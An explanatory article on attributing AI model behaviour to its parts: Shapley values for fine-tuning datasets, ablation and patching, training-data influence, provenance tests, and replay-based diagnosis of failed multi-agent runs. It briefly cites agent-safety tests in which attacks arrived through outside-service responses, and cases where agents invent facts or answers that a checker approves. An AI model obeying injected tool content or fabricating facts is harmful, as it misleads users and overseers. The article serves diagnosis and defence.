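In the earlier example with two fine-tuning datasets, the model gave harmful answers to 2% of test prompts after training on neither dataset, 3% after A alone, 4% after B alone and 30% after A and then B. Leaving out A lowered the rate from 30% to 4%, a drop of 26 points. Leaving out B lowered it to 3%, a drop of 27. The two drops add up to 53 points, although the datasets together raised the rate by 28.

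The extra 25 points are the interaction between the datasets. It vanishes when either dataset is missing, so the drop in each removal test includes all of it, and the drops can't be treated as shares of a total. Adding each dataset separately to the original model misses the interaction, so the gains of 1 and 2 points leave 25 of the 28 unexplained. A developer who wants to repair the model can still rely on the removal tests, because leaving out either dataset would nearly solve the problem.

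Removal tests can also miss components that matter. Suppose A and B contain copies of the same harmful text, and the rate is 30% with A alone, 30% with B alone and 30% with both. Removing either dataset leaves the rate at 30%, so an investigator who tests them one at a time would conclude that neither is responsible. Removing both lowers the rate by 28 points, to 2%. The interaction is 30 − 30 − 30 + 2 = −28, because each dataset makes the other redundant. To find redundant components, the investigator has to remove them in groups.

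### Dividing the effect with the Shapley value

The best-known rule for dividing a joint effect is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the earnings of people who cooperate. Imagine the components joining the system one at a time. Each gets credit for the change in the outcome when it joins, and its share is the average of that credit over all possible joining orders. If *N* is the set of all *n* components and *v*(*S*) is the outcome with only the components in *S*, the share of component *i* is

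φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every subset *S* of *N* that does not contain *i*. For the two datasets this gives

A: [(3 − 2) + (30 − 4)] / 2 = 13.5

B: [(4 − 2) + (30 − 3)] / 2 = 14.5

These shares add up to 28 points. The joining orders are used only for the calculation and are unrelated to the order of training. Both lines use 30% as the rate with the two datasets together.

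Szczepański (2015), in *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures*, lists four requirements that only the Shapley value meets:

- The shares add up to the whole amount.
- A component that never changes the outcome gets nothing.
- Two components that always contribute equally get equal shares.
- If the outcome is the sum of two separate outcomes, each component's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

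The last requirement shows where the figures come from. The rise of 28 points consists of 1 point that appears whenever A is present, 2 points that appear whenever B is present, and 25 points that appear only when both are present. A gets the 1 point and B gets the 2. A and B are interchangeable for the remaining 25, since neither produces any of those points without the other, so each gets 12.5.

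That equal split comes from a fairness rule and doesn't show that A and B are separate causes of 12.5 points each. A might contain instructions for dangerous procedures while B merely weakens the model's refusals, or the other way round, and the shares would be the same as long as the four rates were the same. *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* (2024) states explicitly that only the cost each group of participants incurs counts, "never mind how".

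The shares also don't show whether the datasets interacted. If the rates were 2% with neither dataset, 15.5% with A, 16.5% with B and 30% with both, the effects would be additive, and the Shapley values would again be 13.5 and 14.5. Removing A would then leave a rate of 16.5%, not 4%. In the example with redundant datasets, each gets 14 points, although removing only one of them would not change the rate. A developer deciding what to remove should therefore look at the measured rates, not the shares.

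The shares also depend on the scale used. Applying the same rule to the logarithm of the rate, which suits effects that multiply, lowers A's share of the total from 48% to 45%. The exact calculation needs the outcome for every subset of components, so it is usually infeasible when there are many. Investigators can estimate the shares by sampling at random the orders in which components are added, but each sampled order may still require several rounds of training.

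### When the order of training matters

Training on B and then A gives a rate of 12%, not 30%, so the pair's value depends on the order. *The Shapley Value for n-Person Games in Generalized Characteristic Function Form* (Nowak and Radzik, 1994) extends the Shapley value to groups whose results depend on order. For every sequence, the rule credits each component with the change from adding it to the end of the sequence so far.

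With A first, A raises the rate from 2% to 3% and B raises it from 3% to 30%. With B first, B raises it from 2% to 4% and A raises it from 4% to 12%. The shares are

A: (1 + 8) / 2 = 4.5

B: (27 + 2) / 2 = 14.5

The shares add up to 19 points, the average of the 28-point rise for A then B and the 10-point rise for B then A. But the developer trained on A then B, so the shares fall 9 points short of the actual rise. Those 9 points come from choosing the worse order, and whoever chose it may have supplied neither dataset.

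Szczepański describes a rival rule from Sánchez and Bergantiños, which averages an added component's contribution over every position it could take in the sequence. Adding A to B raises the rate by 26 points if A is placed before B and by 8 if it is placed after, an average of 17. A adds 1 point on its own, so its share is (1 + 17) / 2 = 9. The same calculation gives B a share of 10.

| Method | A | B | Total |
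|---|---|---|---|
| Add each dataset alone | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Remove each dataset | 26 | 27 | 53 |
| Shapley value, using only A then B | 13.5 | 14.5 | 28 |
| Ordered version, newcomer goes last | 4.5 | 14.5 | 19 |
| Ordered version, newcomer goes anywhere | 9 | 10 | 19 |

Each ordered version is the only rule that satisfies its own list of reasonable requirements, yet the credit the two versions give A differs by a factor of two. Szczepański shows why with a group that earns something in only one order. The rule of Nowak and Radzik gives all the credit to whoever comes last in that order, while the other rule gives every member the same share.

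An investigator who cares only about the actual run could measure the rate after each stage, which assigns 1 point to A and 27 to B. The two scores add up to 28, and the method requires only a copy of the model saved between the stages. But it attributes the whole interaction to B only because B came second.

### Removing parts of a trained network

Testing a dataset's effect by removing it requires retraining the model, but a researcher can disable a part inside a trained network and see the result immediately. Such parts include neurons and *attention heads*, which carry information from one position in a text to another. They are components in the same sense as datasets or prompts, but at a finer level of detail.

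The result depends on what replaces the part. Setting its weights or its output to zero is common, but Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, warn that this doesn't really remove the part. The rest of the network now receives inputs unlike those it had in training, which may cause some of the change. *Activation patching* uses a more natural replacement. The investigator runs the model on a prompt that produces the behaviour and on a similar one that doesn't, then repeats the first run with one part's output copied from the second.

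Each replacement needs its own run, which takes a lot of computation in a large model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron outputs for a single prompt of 1,024 words and word fragments in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. They study a shortcut that estimates the effect of every replacement from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation. It multiplies the change in each part's output between the two runs by the gradient, thereby treating the rest of the network as linear.

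This shortcut can miss important parts when their effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head raises a score by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.5. If the shortcut overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, it gives 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce the problem by repeating the estimate, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer. They then patch the highest-ranked parts individually to remove false positives, and patch random groups of the rest to put an upper bound on the effects they may have missed.

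Even accurate scores for individual parts may not sum to the parts' combined effect. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks attention heads by score and sums the scores for groups of heads, but does not assume that the sum equals the effect of replacing the group, because later steps in the network can be non-linear. It also notes that restoring a behaviour by replacing certain heads doesn't prove that those heads could produce it alone, since all the other parts were still running.

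### Predicting ablations with additive scores

Shah and colleagues take a different approach, which tests whether additive scores work well enough to be useful. Their method, COAR, has three steps:

1. Pick a random set of components, set their weights to zero, and record the model's output on one example. Repeat this many thousands of times with different sets.
2. Fit a linear model in which the output equals a constant plus a score for each component left in place.
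3. Ablate new random sets, and compare the results with the linear model's predictions.

In one experiment, the components were 2,306 convolutional filters, which detect patterns in images, in a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Shah and colleagues fitted the scores to 50,000 ablations, each of 10% of the filters. When they used the scores to predict the results of new ablations of the same size, the average correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.74. It fell to 0.70 for ablations of 12.5% of the filters and 0.68 for 15%. In a larger network with 22,720 filters, the correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.34 for scores from removing one filter at a time.

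A correlation of 0.74 means that additive scores account for only about 55% of the variation, but the scores were good enough to guide repairs. Shah and colleagues trained a classifier on images in which a blue square marked half of the aeroplanes. Adding the square to other test images then cut accuracy from 89% to 37%. They used the scores to choose 25 filters to disable, about 1% of the total, which raised accuracy on images with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on normal images by no more than 1%.

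#### Why additive scores can work despite interactions

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a network's components interact in highly non-linear ways and that it isn't obvious in advance why a linear model should predict anything. The invented datasets suggest part of the reason it can. Suppose an investigator leaves out each dataset at random half the time and fits additive scores to the four rates, 2%, 3%, 4% and 30%. The best fit gives A a score of 13.5 and B a score of 14.5, the same as their Shapley values. It misses every rate by 6.25 points and predicts an impossible −4.25% with neither dataset, yet its predictions correlate at 0.85 with the actual rates.

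If the investigator leaves out each dataset only 10% of the time, the correlation rises to 0.98, although the interaction is still 25 points. Both datasets are now missing in just 1% of cases, so those cases barely affect the fit. The scores change to 23.5 for A and 24.5 for B, and the prediction with neither dataset gets even worse, at about −18%.

Additive scores can therefore predict well when the new ablations resemble the ones used for fitting and stay close to the complete system, but they predict poorly for very different combinations. The drop from 0.74 to 0.68 in the CIFAR-10 experiment is consistent with this. A published score also means little without the ablation rate used to compute it, since A's score depends as much on that rate as on the dataset.

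#### What newer methods find

Additive methods still do well on some tasks. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) uses a linear breakdown of the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model to calculate how strongly each part influences later layers. The scores closely matched the damage from cutting each part's connection to later attention heads or feed-forward layers, with rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.90 within layers. The 156 cuts were made separately, so the result shows that linear scores can rank individual parts but doesn't show whether they predict what happens when several parts fail together.

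Methods that account for interactions tend to do better on groups of components. *ProxySPEX* (2025) estimated interactions among 96 attention heads in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, then used them to choose which heads to keep. The reduced models scored higher than those from two other methods, however many heads were kept. An earlier method, *SPEX* (2025), applies the same idea to a model's input text. On long inputs, it predicted the effect of masking parts of the text much better than additive scores did. In a passage of 128 sentences, it identified three that mattered jointly.

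Such methods avoid testing every combination by assuming that only a few interactions are large. Looking only at interactions between pairs may not be enough. *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (2026) notes that when three quantities are all linked in pairs, the pairwise links can't show whether they come from three unrelated effects or from a single effect that involves all three.

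Computation is another obstacle, because COAR fits a new set of scores for each example. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) instead uses a few ablations to learn how to turn a model's attention weights into scores, and aims to score new examples without more ablations. It still adds up the scores, so it reduces the computation but doesn't account for interactions.

### Attributing an output to training data

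The same questions arise for individual training examples. The standard measure is *leave-one-out influence*, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) defines as the change in a model's error on a test example when the model is retrained without one training example. Measuring it for every example in a training set of 10,000 requires training 10,001 models.

*Influence functions* avoid the retraining by estimating the change from the gradients and curvature of the finished model. But because they use only the finished model, they give two identical training examples the same score, even if one came at the start of training and the other at the end. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is wrong for large language models, which are often trained on each example only once and in a particular order.

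They use *trajectory-specific leave-one-out*, which asks what would have happened if one example had been missing from one step of training while every other step used the same data in the same order. If the example was used at step *s* of *T*, the resulting change in test error is approximately

η<sub>*s*</sub> *g*<sub>test</sub> · [(*I* − η<sub>*T*−1</sub>*H*<sub>*T*−1</sub>) … (*I* − η<sub>*s*+1</sub>*H*<sub>*s*+1</sub>)] *g<sub>s</sub>*.

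Here *g<sub>s</sub>* is the example's gradient at step *s*, *g*<sub>test</sub> is the test example's gradient in the finished model, *I* is the identity matrix, and each *H* is the curvature matrix at a later step. The product in square brackets describes how later training changes the example's effect on the weights.

In the earlier model with one weight, each step covers half the distance to its target, so every later step halves what remains of an earlier change. If an example moves the weight by 0.5 and three more steps follow, 0.0625 is left. If the later steps changed other weights instead, the whole 0.5 would remain. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early text about quantum computing, whose influence shrinks if many similar texts follow, because the model would have learned much the same without it. The text keeps more of its influence if it remains one of the few on the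 subject.

This is the same problem as with redundant datasets. The model may have learned everything it knows about quantum computing from a hundred similar texts, yet removing any one of them changes almost nothing. Accounting for the order of training gives more accurate estimates of what removing a text would do, but those estimates still don't measure each text's share of the model's knowledge.

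Wang and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of retraining a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The estimates correlated strongly with the real effects, while influence functions correlated only very weakly. The researchers then applied the method to a Pythia model with 410 million weights. Examples from a short period at the start of training had a large influence on the final model, those from a long middle period had little, and influence rose gradually towards the end. Later data therefore did not always matter more in this model.

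Because of timing, an exact copy of a test passage may not be the most influential training text. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles and tested it on a passage about a military video game that was also in the training data. After one pass through the data, the most influential text was a different one, about the history of war. After the second and third passes, the exact copy was the most influential.

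An investigator can use this method only if the developer stored information about each example's gradient at every step of training. This data took up 171 gigabytes for the Pythia model, which Wang and colleagues trained on 1% of a standard collection of text. The formula also assumes a simpler training algorithm than most developers use. Wang and colleagues found that the formula still worked as an approximation, but they checked it against retraining only in the small network.

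Interactions between examples also matter here. *GRASP* (2026) predicts how retraining a model on different subsets of the data will change its performance. Adding interaction terms to an additive predictor raised the average rank correlation with the actual results from 0.086 to 0.360. The predictor also put 62.3% of pairs of subsets in the right order, up from 52.8%, where guessing would give about 50%. The interaction terms helped most at high learning rates, as the earlier calculation of order effects would suggest. Even with these terms, the predictions remain fairly weak.

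### Testing a model's ancestry

Sometimes an investigator doesn't know which components were present. For example, a supplier may suspect that a competitor's chatbot is a fine-tuned copy of its own model but have no access to the weights. Comparing the two models' answers is an unreliable test. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and another derived from it.

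Their test relies on the order of training. A language model retains recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones, and traces of this order survive fine-tuning, as older writing shows through on a parchment called a *palimpsest*. The supplier takes a random sample of its training texts, measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each one, and calculates the rank correlation between these probabilities and the texts' positions in training. If the supplier shuffled its data at random and the suspect model has no connection with that training run, any correlation is due to chance. The supplier can therefore calculate the *p*-value, which is the exact probability that an unrelated model would produce a correlation at least as strong as the one it found.

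Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 billion to 12 billion weights. The *p*-value was at most about 10<sup>−8</sup> in all but six cases. Three of the exceptions were small models that escaped detection but had become much worse at predicting text. The test also seems to have exposed an error in the documentation of a widely used Pythia model. According to the documentation, the model was trained on a version of the data without duplicates, but the model's probabilities matched the training order of the version with duplicates, with a *p*-value of 10<sup>−60</sup>.

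A supplier that has only some text from the suspect model faces a harder task. One method matches phrases in the text against different parts of the training data, but it needed several hundred thousand tokens to give a clear result. Another retrains copies of the supplier's model on the last part of the data in a new order. It needed only a few hundred tokens, but most of the experiments used tiny models, and it stopped giving a clear result when the suspect model's developer had fine-tuned it on a number of documents equal to 1% of the original training set.

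This approach partly avoids the non-identifiability that Hopkins and colleagues describe. A model's answers alone don't reveal its ancestors, but someone who has kept a record of the random order in which one particular ancestor saw its training data can check for that ancestor. The check requires this record, and many developers are reluctant to disclose their training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could reveal the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, to an independent examiner.

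#### Traces of training order inside a model

An investigator with access to a model's internal activations may be able to estimate when the model learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on six datasets, one after another. Each dataset contained questions and answers about different famous people. The researchers replaced the people's names with random strings so that the model could not draw on earlier knowledge. When they then asked the model about these people, its average activations for the six datasets lined up in training order along one direction in activation space.

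A simple classifier could use the activations to tell people in the first dataset from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people it had not seen before. It was less accurate at telling neighbouring datasets apart. After 30 more training passes through all six datasets mixed together, it was still right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The signal is ambiguous evidence of a model's history, though. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model again on one of the earlier datasets, that dataset moved to the "most recent" end, and some of the others swapped places. Training on a dataset for 15 passes instead of 5 also made it look more recent. An investigator who didn't know the schedule could mistake a long early stage for a short late one. The classifier also needs training examples from known stages. Neither recency nor repetition measures how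 much a dataset contributed to a particular answer.

### Why an ancestor is not necessarily a cause

Even if the test of Kuditipudi and colleagues confirms that a base model is an ancestor of the clinic's app, this doesn't show that the base model caused the missing drug. The test combines the probabilities of many training texts, none of which has to concern medicine, and its result would be the same whether the summary was perfect or faulty. The drug may have disappeared because of the hospital data, the prompt or the filter.

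A tiny *p*-value does not mean a large contribution either. Kuditipudi and colleagues typically measured correlations between 0.001 and 0.1. With a million texts, a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard errors from zero, which gives a *p*-value below 10<sup>−22</sup>, yet training order would account for only 0.01% of the variation in the ranks. Using more texts would lower the *p*-value further without changing the base model's role in any answer. In one case, the test detected the order of a model's first pass through its data even after the model had trained on another 2.3 trillion words and word fragments, which could have changed its behaviour substantially.

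To find out what the base model contributed to the summary, the developer needs to fine-tune another base model on the same hospital data, keep the prompt and filter unchanged, and run the same visit through both versions several times, since a model's output can vary by chance. If the drug reliably appears with the new base model and not with the old one, the choice of base model made a difference in this app. This result depends on the replacement, because a third base model might also omit the drug. Other components may also have contributed to the omission. For example, a small change to the prompt might make the old base model include the drug, which would let the developer fix the summary without changing suppliers.

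## Investigating a failed run and assigning responsibility

When an agent system fails, the developer usually has to explain one run. Several models and tools may have acted in turn over dozens of steps, and an early mistake may not show until the end. The main evidence is the *trace*, the recorded sequence of inputs, outputs and actions in that run. Developers test possible explanations mainly by *replay*, running the system again from a recorded point with one thing changed.

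Suppose the clinic adds a group of agents that write referral letters, and one run goes like this:

1. A planner lists what the letter needs.
2. A search agent looks up the patient's kidney-function result but retrieves last year's figure by mistake.
3. A writer drafts the letter.
4. A checker, whose job is to compare figures with the patient's record, approves the draft.
5. The system sends the letter with the wrong figure.

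### How to investigate one run

Anyone who reads this trace can see that step 2 went wrong, but not how likely the letter was to be right if step 2 had gone well, or how likely the system was to recover anyway. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a label based on a finished trace cannot separate a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. In their example, from a collection of agent-safety tests, responses from outside services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks. That figure doesn't show that the route is especially dangerous, because 84.6% of the test tasks delivered their attack that way.

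A sounder investigation has six steps:

1. Preserve the trace, including everything each component received, before logs expire or someone repairs the system.
2. Fix the versions and settings. The replay needs the same models, prompts and sampling settings, and the tools should return their recorded responses. If someone has since corrected the patient's record, a live search could make the error vanish for the wrong reason.
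3. Replay the run with nothing changed, to check that the restored system behaves like the original.
4. Change one thing. Here the investigator puts the right figure into step 2 and lets the system continue. As a control, the investigator also replays step 2 with the wrong figure and lets the system continue from there.
5. Repeat both versions, because the later steps can turn out differently each time.
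6. State the result as a probability.

Suppose the letter is correct in 20 of 20 replays with the right figure and 10 of 20 with the wrong one. The investigator can report that correcting step 2 raised the chance of a correct letter by about 50 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 24 to 70. With only one replay of each version, both letters could easily have been correct, and the investigator might have concluded that step 2 didn't matter.

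Investigators need to repeat runs even when a developer has turned off deliberate randomness. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) notes that the outputs of models on shared servers still vary, partly because rounding errors depend on how the server groups requests. In Shah's tests, a local model handling one request at a time with a fixed random seed did replay exactly.

#### Checking that the replay is faithful

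The check in step 3 is easy to get wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a test environment at 24 points and restarted from each. They used a fixed program in place of a model, and some of the environment's tools failed at random. The restarted runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 cases when 20% failed.

Five restarts from the same point nevertheless agreed with one another every time, because they all began from the same wrong position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. The saved state had left out the current position. Saving it as well made all 24 match the original. An investigator therefore has to compare replays with the original run, or with a fresh run rebuilt from the beginning, and not only with each other. Checking outcomes alone would also have missed the problem, since the final scores never differed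 in this experiment.

Investigators may be unable to replay a run exactly if the model is on another company's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp suggest testing instead whether replays with nothing changed match live runs on a chosen measure, within a margin set in advance.

#### Changing what the agent sees or what it did

An investigator can change the record that an agent reads without changing anything outside that record. If the search agent had also written the wrong figure into the patient's file, correcting only the conversation would leave the file wrong. Replaying the run from the corrected conversation would then measure only the effect of what the later agents read. To measure the whole effect of the error, the investigator would have to restart the run from a point before the error happened. The difference can be large. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a test in which coding agents fixed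 58.9% of bugs when each task began with a correctly repaired program, but 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier repairs.

A model's response to a statement can depend as much on the statement's apparent source as on its content. In another experiment they cite, researchers took a false claim from a model's own reasoning and presented the same words as coming from a user, a tool or memory. This raised the rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. So a replay that corrects an error should put the corrected text in the same place, and attribute it to the same source, as the text it replaces.

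### Two definitions of the decisive step

Many investigators look for a single decisive step, but researchers disagree about what makes a step decisive. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, choose the point at which failure becomes inevitable:

*t*\* = the smallest *t* such that every possible continuation after step *t* fails.

In the referral run, the checker could still have caught the wrong figure after step 2. Once the checker approved the draft at step 4, nothing else could catch the error, so step 4 is the decisive step. Chen and colleagues give almost the same example, in which an agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to catch it two steps later. They attribute the failure to the verifier.

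In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the earliest action whose correction would reverse the failure. The right figure at step 2 would have made the letter correct, so step 2 is the decisive step. The labelling rules in *SearchAuditor* (2026), which covers agents that run long searches, also favour the early step. The rules state that almost every failed run could in theory have been rescued later, so a missed rescue doesn't make the original error any less decisive.

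The choice affects what the developer repairs. Improving the checker may catch wrong figures from many sources, while improving the search agent helps even in systems without a checker. If different companies supply the two agents, the choice also affects which company gets the blame.

#### What chance does to the definitions

Both definitions are hard to apply literally when outcomes vary. Suppose the checker catches a wrong figure half the time, the system then corrects it, and nothing else goes wrong. These are the chances of a correct letter:

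| Step replayed | Original action repeated | Action corrected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| Step 4 | 0% | 100% | 100 points |

Correcting either step always produces a correct letter, but correcting step 4 makes a bigger difference because half of the runs with a wrong figure at step 2 would have recovered anyway. A developer learns more from the four percentages than from the name of either step.

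Shah instead has the agent redo the decision at one step and continue from there. Suppose the search agent finds the right figure on 60% of new attempts. Restarting at step 2 then gives a correct letter 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of the time. Restarting at step 1 also gives 80%, because every later step is redone too, even though the planner did nothing wrong. Restarting at step 3 or 4 gives 50%, and restarting at step 5 gives 0%. To avoid blaming the planner, Shah picks the latest step at which a new attempt makes a measurable difference, which here is step 4. Shah has validated the method only on artificial examples with known causes.

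Several errors may also contribute to one failure. If no single correction fully reverses it, Wang and colleagues choose the one that reduces the failure most. In one of their cases, agents had to find a missing character in a short computer program. One agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, another passed them on at step 9, and a third invented an answer at step 12. Wang and colleagues chose step 12, so their rule can also select a late step. But a language model estimated the effect of each correction, and nobody reran the agents to check. If either of two errors is enough to spoil the result, correcting only one changes nothing, as with the redundant datasets in the earlier removal tests.

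### How accurately can people and models find the step?

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) started research on automating this work by introducing Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, or around 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. Language models identified the responsible agent with at most 53.5% accuracy and the responsible step with at most 14.2%.

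One reason for the low scores is that the logs contained what the agents wrote but not everything they read. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably diagnose at least 21% of these failures from such logs. They collected 220 new failures with full traces from three agent systems, and tested how much the extra information helped GPT-4o, now an old model:

| Information available | Correct agent | Correct step |
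|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Full trace and replay | 67% | 33% |

Seeing what each agent had received helped much more than replay did. Replay yielded only about seven more correct steps out of 220. The replays also stopped three steps after each correction, so they tested whether an agent's behaviour improved soon afterwards, not whether the whole task succeeded. In all three rows, the model was given either the right answer to the task or whether the finished code had passed its tests. Without that information, its step accuracy with a full trace was 26%.

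Early errors can be especially hard to find. In the Magentic-One system, the model identified 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. The consequences of a bad plan may not appear until much later, whereas a late error often leaves an obvious inconsistency nearby.

Newer models and methods have improved on the original results. Wang and colleagues tested six models on Who&When, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their method maps how the steps in a run depend on one another, then examines the most suspicious part more closely. On average, it identified the step responsible for the failure 45% of the time for automatically designed systems, whose runs averaged 9 steps, but only 21% of the time for a hand-built system whose runs averaged 52. These models are about a year old, and the method uses the correct answer to the task.

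#### Disagreement between annotators

All of these percentages measure agreement with human labels, which are uncertain. Chen and colleagues' three annotators first worked independently. Their agreement with each other was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. They then discussed the doubtful cases until everyone agreed.

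The three experts who labelled 289 runs for *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also disagreed over which steps caused the failure, in up to about 60% of cases. Their instructions left more room for disagreement. Chen and colleagues gave their annotators a definition and asked for a single step, whereas these experts could mark any number of steps and had no guidance on what counted as the right strategy. For instance, one analyst might expect an agent to search the web before writing code, while another accepts either approach. In and colleagues conclude that several attributions can be valid at once, and that earlier benchmarks often marked reasonable answers as wrong.

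A model can also score well without diagnosing anything. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always naming the last step is right 88% of the time on one set of customer-service failures and 96% on another. A high score therefore means little unless researchers compare it with the score from a simple rule like this.

Inserting a known error into a run avoids the need to judge which error caused the failure. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failures whose creators inserted one error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. This makes the labels much more reliable, but every failure has exactly one inserted cause, so the collection is of little use for studying faults that overlap.

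### Testing a diagnosis by replay

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, score a diagnosis of a failed run by how much the proposed change raises the success rate. They built a simulated back office for an online shop and collected 62 runs, averaging 66 steps, in which small models failed at tasks such as refunding late deliveries. A diagnosing model received each complete run, along with the fact that the run had failed, and could replace one action. The original agent then continued from that point five times with the replacement and five times with its original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

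As a control, Canale and Soulis restarted the agents at a random step without correcting anything, and the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. A developer who tried one correction and saw the system succeed could easily credit the correction with a recovery that would have happened anyway.

Among 13 recent models, Grok 4.7 had the highest score, a gain of 51.3 percentage points with a 95% interval of 40 to 63. None of the differences between models remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is unreliable. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. For 5 of the 62 failures, no model produced even one continuation that repaired the run.

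GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with other models about which step was responsible for a failure, doing so in 87% of cases, but it ranked eighth at repairing the failures. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures twice, it chose the same step only 74% of the time, so a developer should get several diagnoses before paying for replays.

#### One failure, five kinds of correction

The models disagreed most on a case in which an agent had 44 steps to work out a customer's compensation, pay it and send a confirmation email. The agent failed because the email was missing or incomplete. The table shows what happened when each proposed correction replaced the original action.

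| Diagnosing model | Step | New action | Successes after the change | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 and six others | 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6 Luna | 43 | Send a different email | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | Look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
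| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | Pay a larger refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Changing the email looks like the best repair, but failure was not yet inevitable at step 43, because one of the five continuations succeeded even after the original email. Chen and colleagues' definition, read literally, points to step 44, where the agent closed the task. An investigator looking for the earliest effective correction would have to go back at least to step 34, where looking up an order led to success in three of five continuations.

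Five continuations are too few to settle that point, because a split as uneven as three successes against none would occur about one time in six even if the lookup at step 34 had no effect. The larger refund also shows that acting on a wrong diagnosis can leave the system worse off than making no correction.

Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their score rewards an effective repair, which may not correct the earliest cause. Replay is also unusually easy in their simulated shop, because the investigator can undo a refund by restoring the saved state. A developer cannot undo real payments and emails that way, so has to replay them against simulated tools, which may not behave exactly like the real ones.

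### Overlapping faults in a real service

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a diagnosis in which several faults overlapped. In August and early September 2025, users complained that the company's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic eventually found three separate faults:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first. A routine change to how the company spread its traffic on 29 August then made it more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16%.
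- From 25 August, a faulty server setting occasionally made very unlikely words or characters probable, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions.
- A change to the code that selects each next word, released at about the same time, exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The bug could make the system overlook the most probable word.

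The faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different types of hardware, so together they looked like a random decline with no single cause. Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the problem, partly because the models often recovered from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen the errors.

The faults also depended on other changes. The routing error stayed small until the traffic change spread it. The compiler bug had been present for months, hidden by a workaround that engineers removed because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. An investigator who tested only the newest code might have blamed that code alone, although it did harm only in combination with the old bug. The bug was also hard to reproduce, because it came and went with unrelated details, such as which operations ran before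 it and whether debugging tools were on.

Once Anthropic had found the three faults, it could correct each one separately. This gave it firmer evidence about causes than OpenAI got by withdrawing its whole GPT-4o update. A user who received a bad answer in August still could not tell which fault had caused it without knowing which server had produced the answer.

Investigations of agents can involve far more material. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 on a case in which about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Qi, Ma and colleagues observe in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) that manual diagnosis becomes inefficient and hard to scale as runs get longer and agents depend more closely on each other.

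### Which records to keep

An investigator can only replay what somebody recorded. For the clinic's system, the most useful records are these:

| Record | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Copies of the model after each training stage, edit and compression step | To find the operation after which the behaviour changed |
| The order of those operations | Because the same operations in another order can give a different model |
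| The complete input at every step, including text that the system added | To see what each component knew when it acted |
| Sampling settings, random seeds and the position in the random sequence | To repeat the same random choices |
| Every tool's inputs and responses | Because a live tool may give a different response later |
| The server, software version and routing for each request | To detect faults like the ones at Anthropic |

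Developers can collect much of this without rewriting their agents. Chen and colleagues placed a small program between each agent system and its language model to forward every request and save a copy of it with the response. They also stored the task, the list of agents, their prompts and tools, and the system's code, because a trace is hard to interpret without knowing what each agent was supposed to do.

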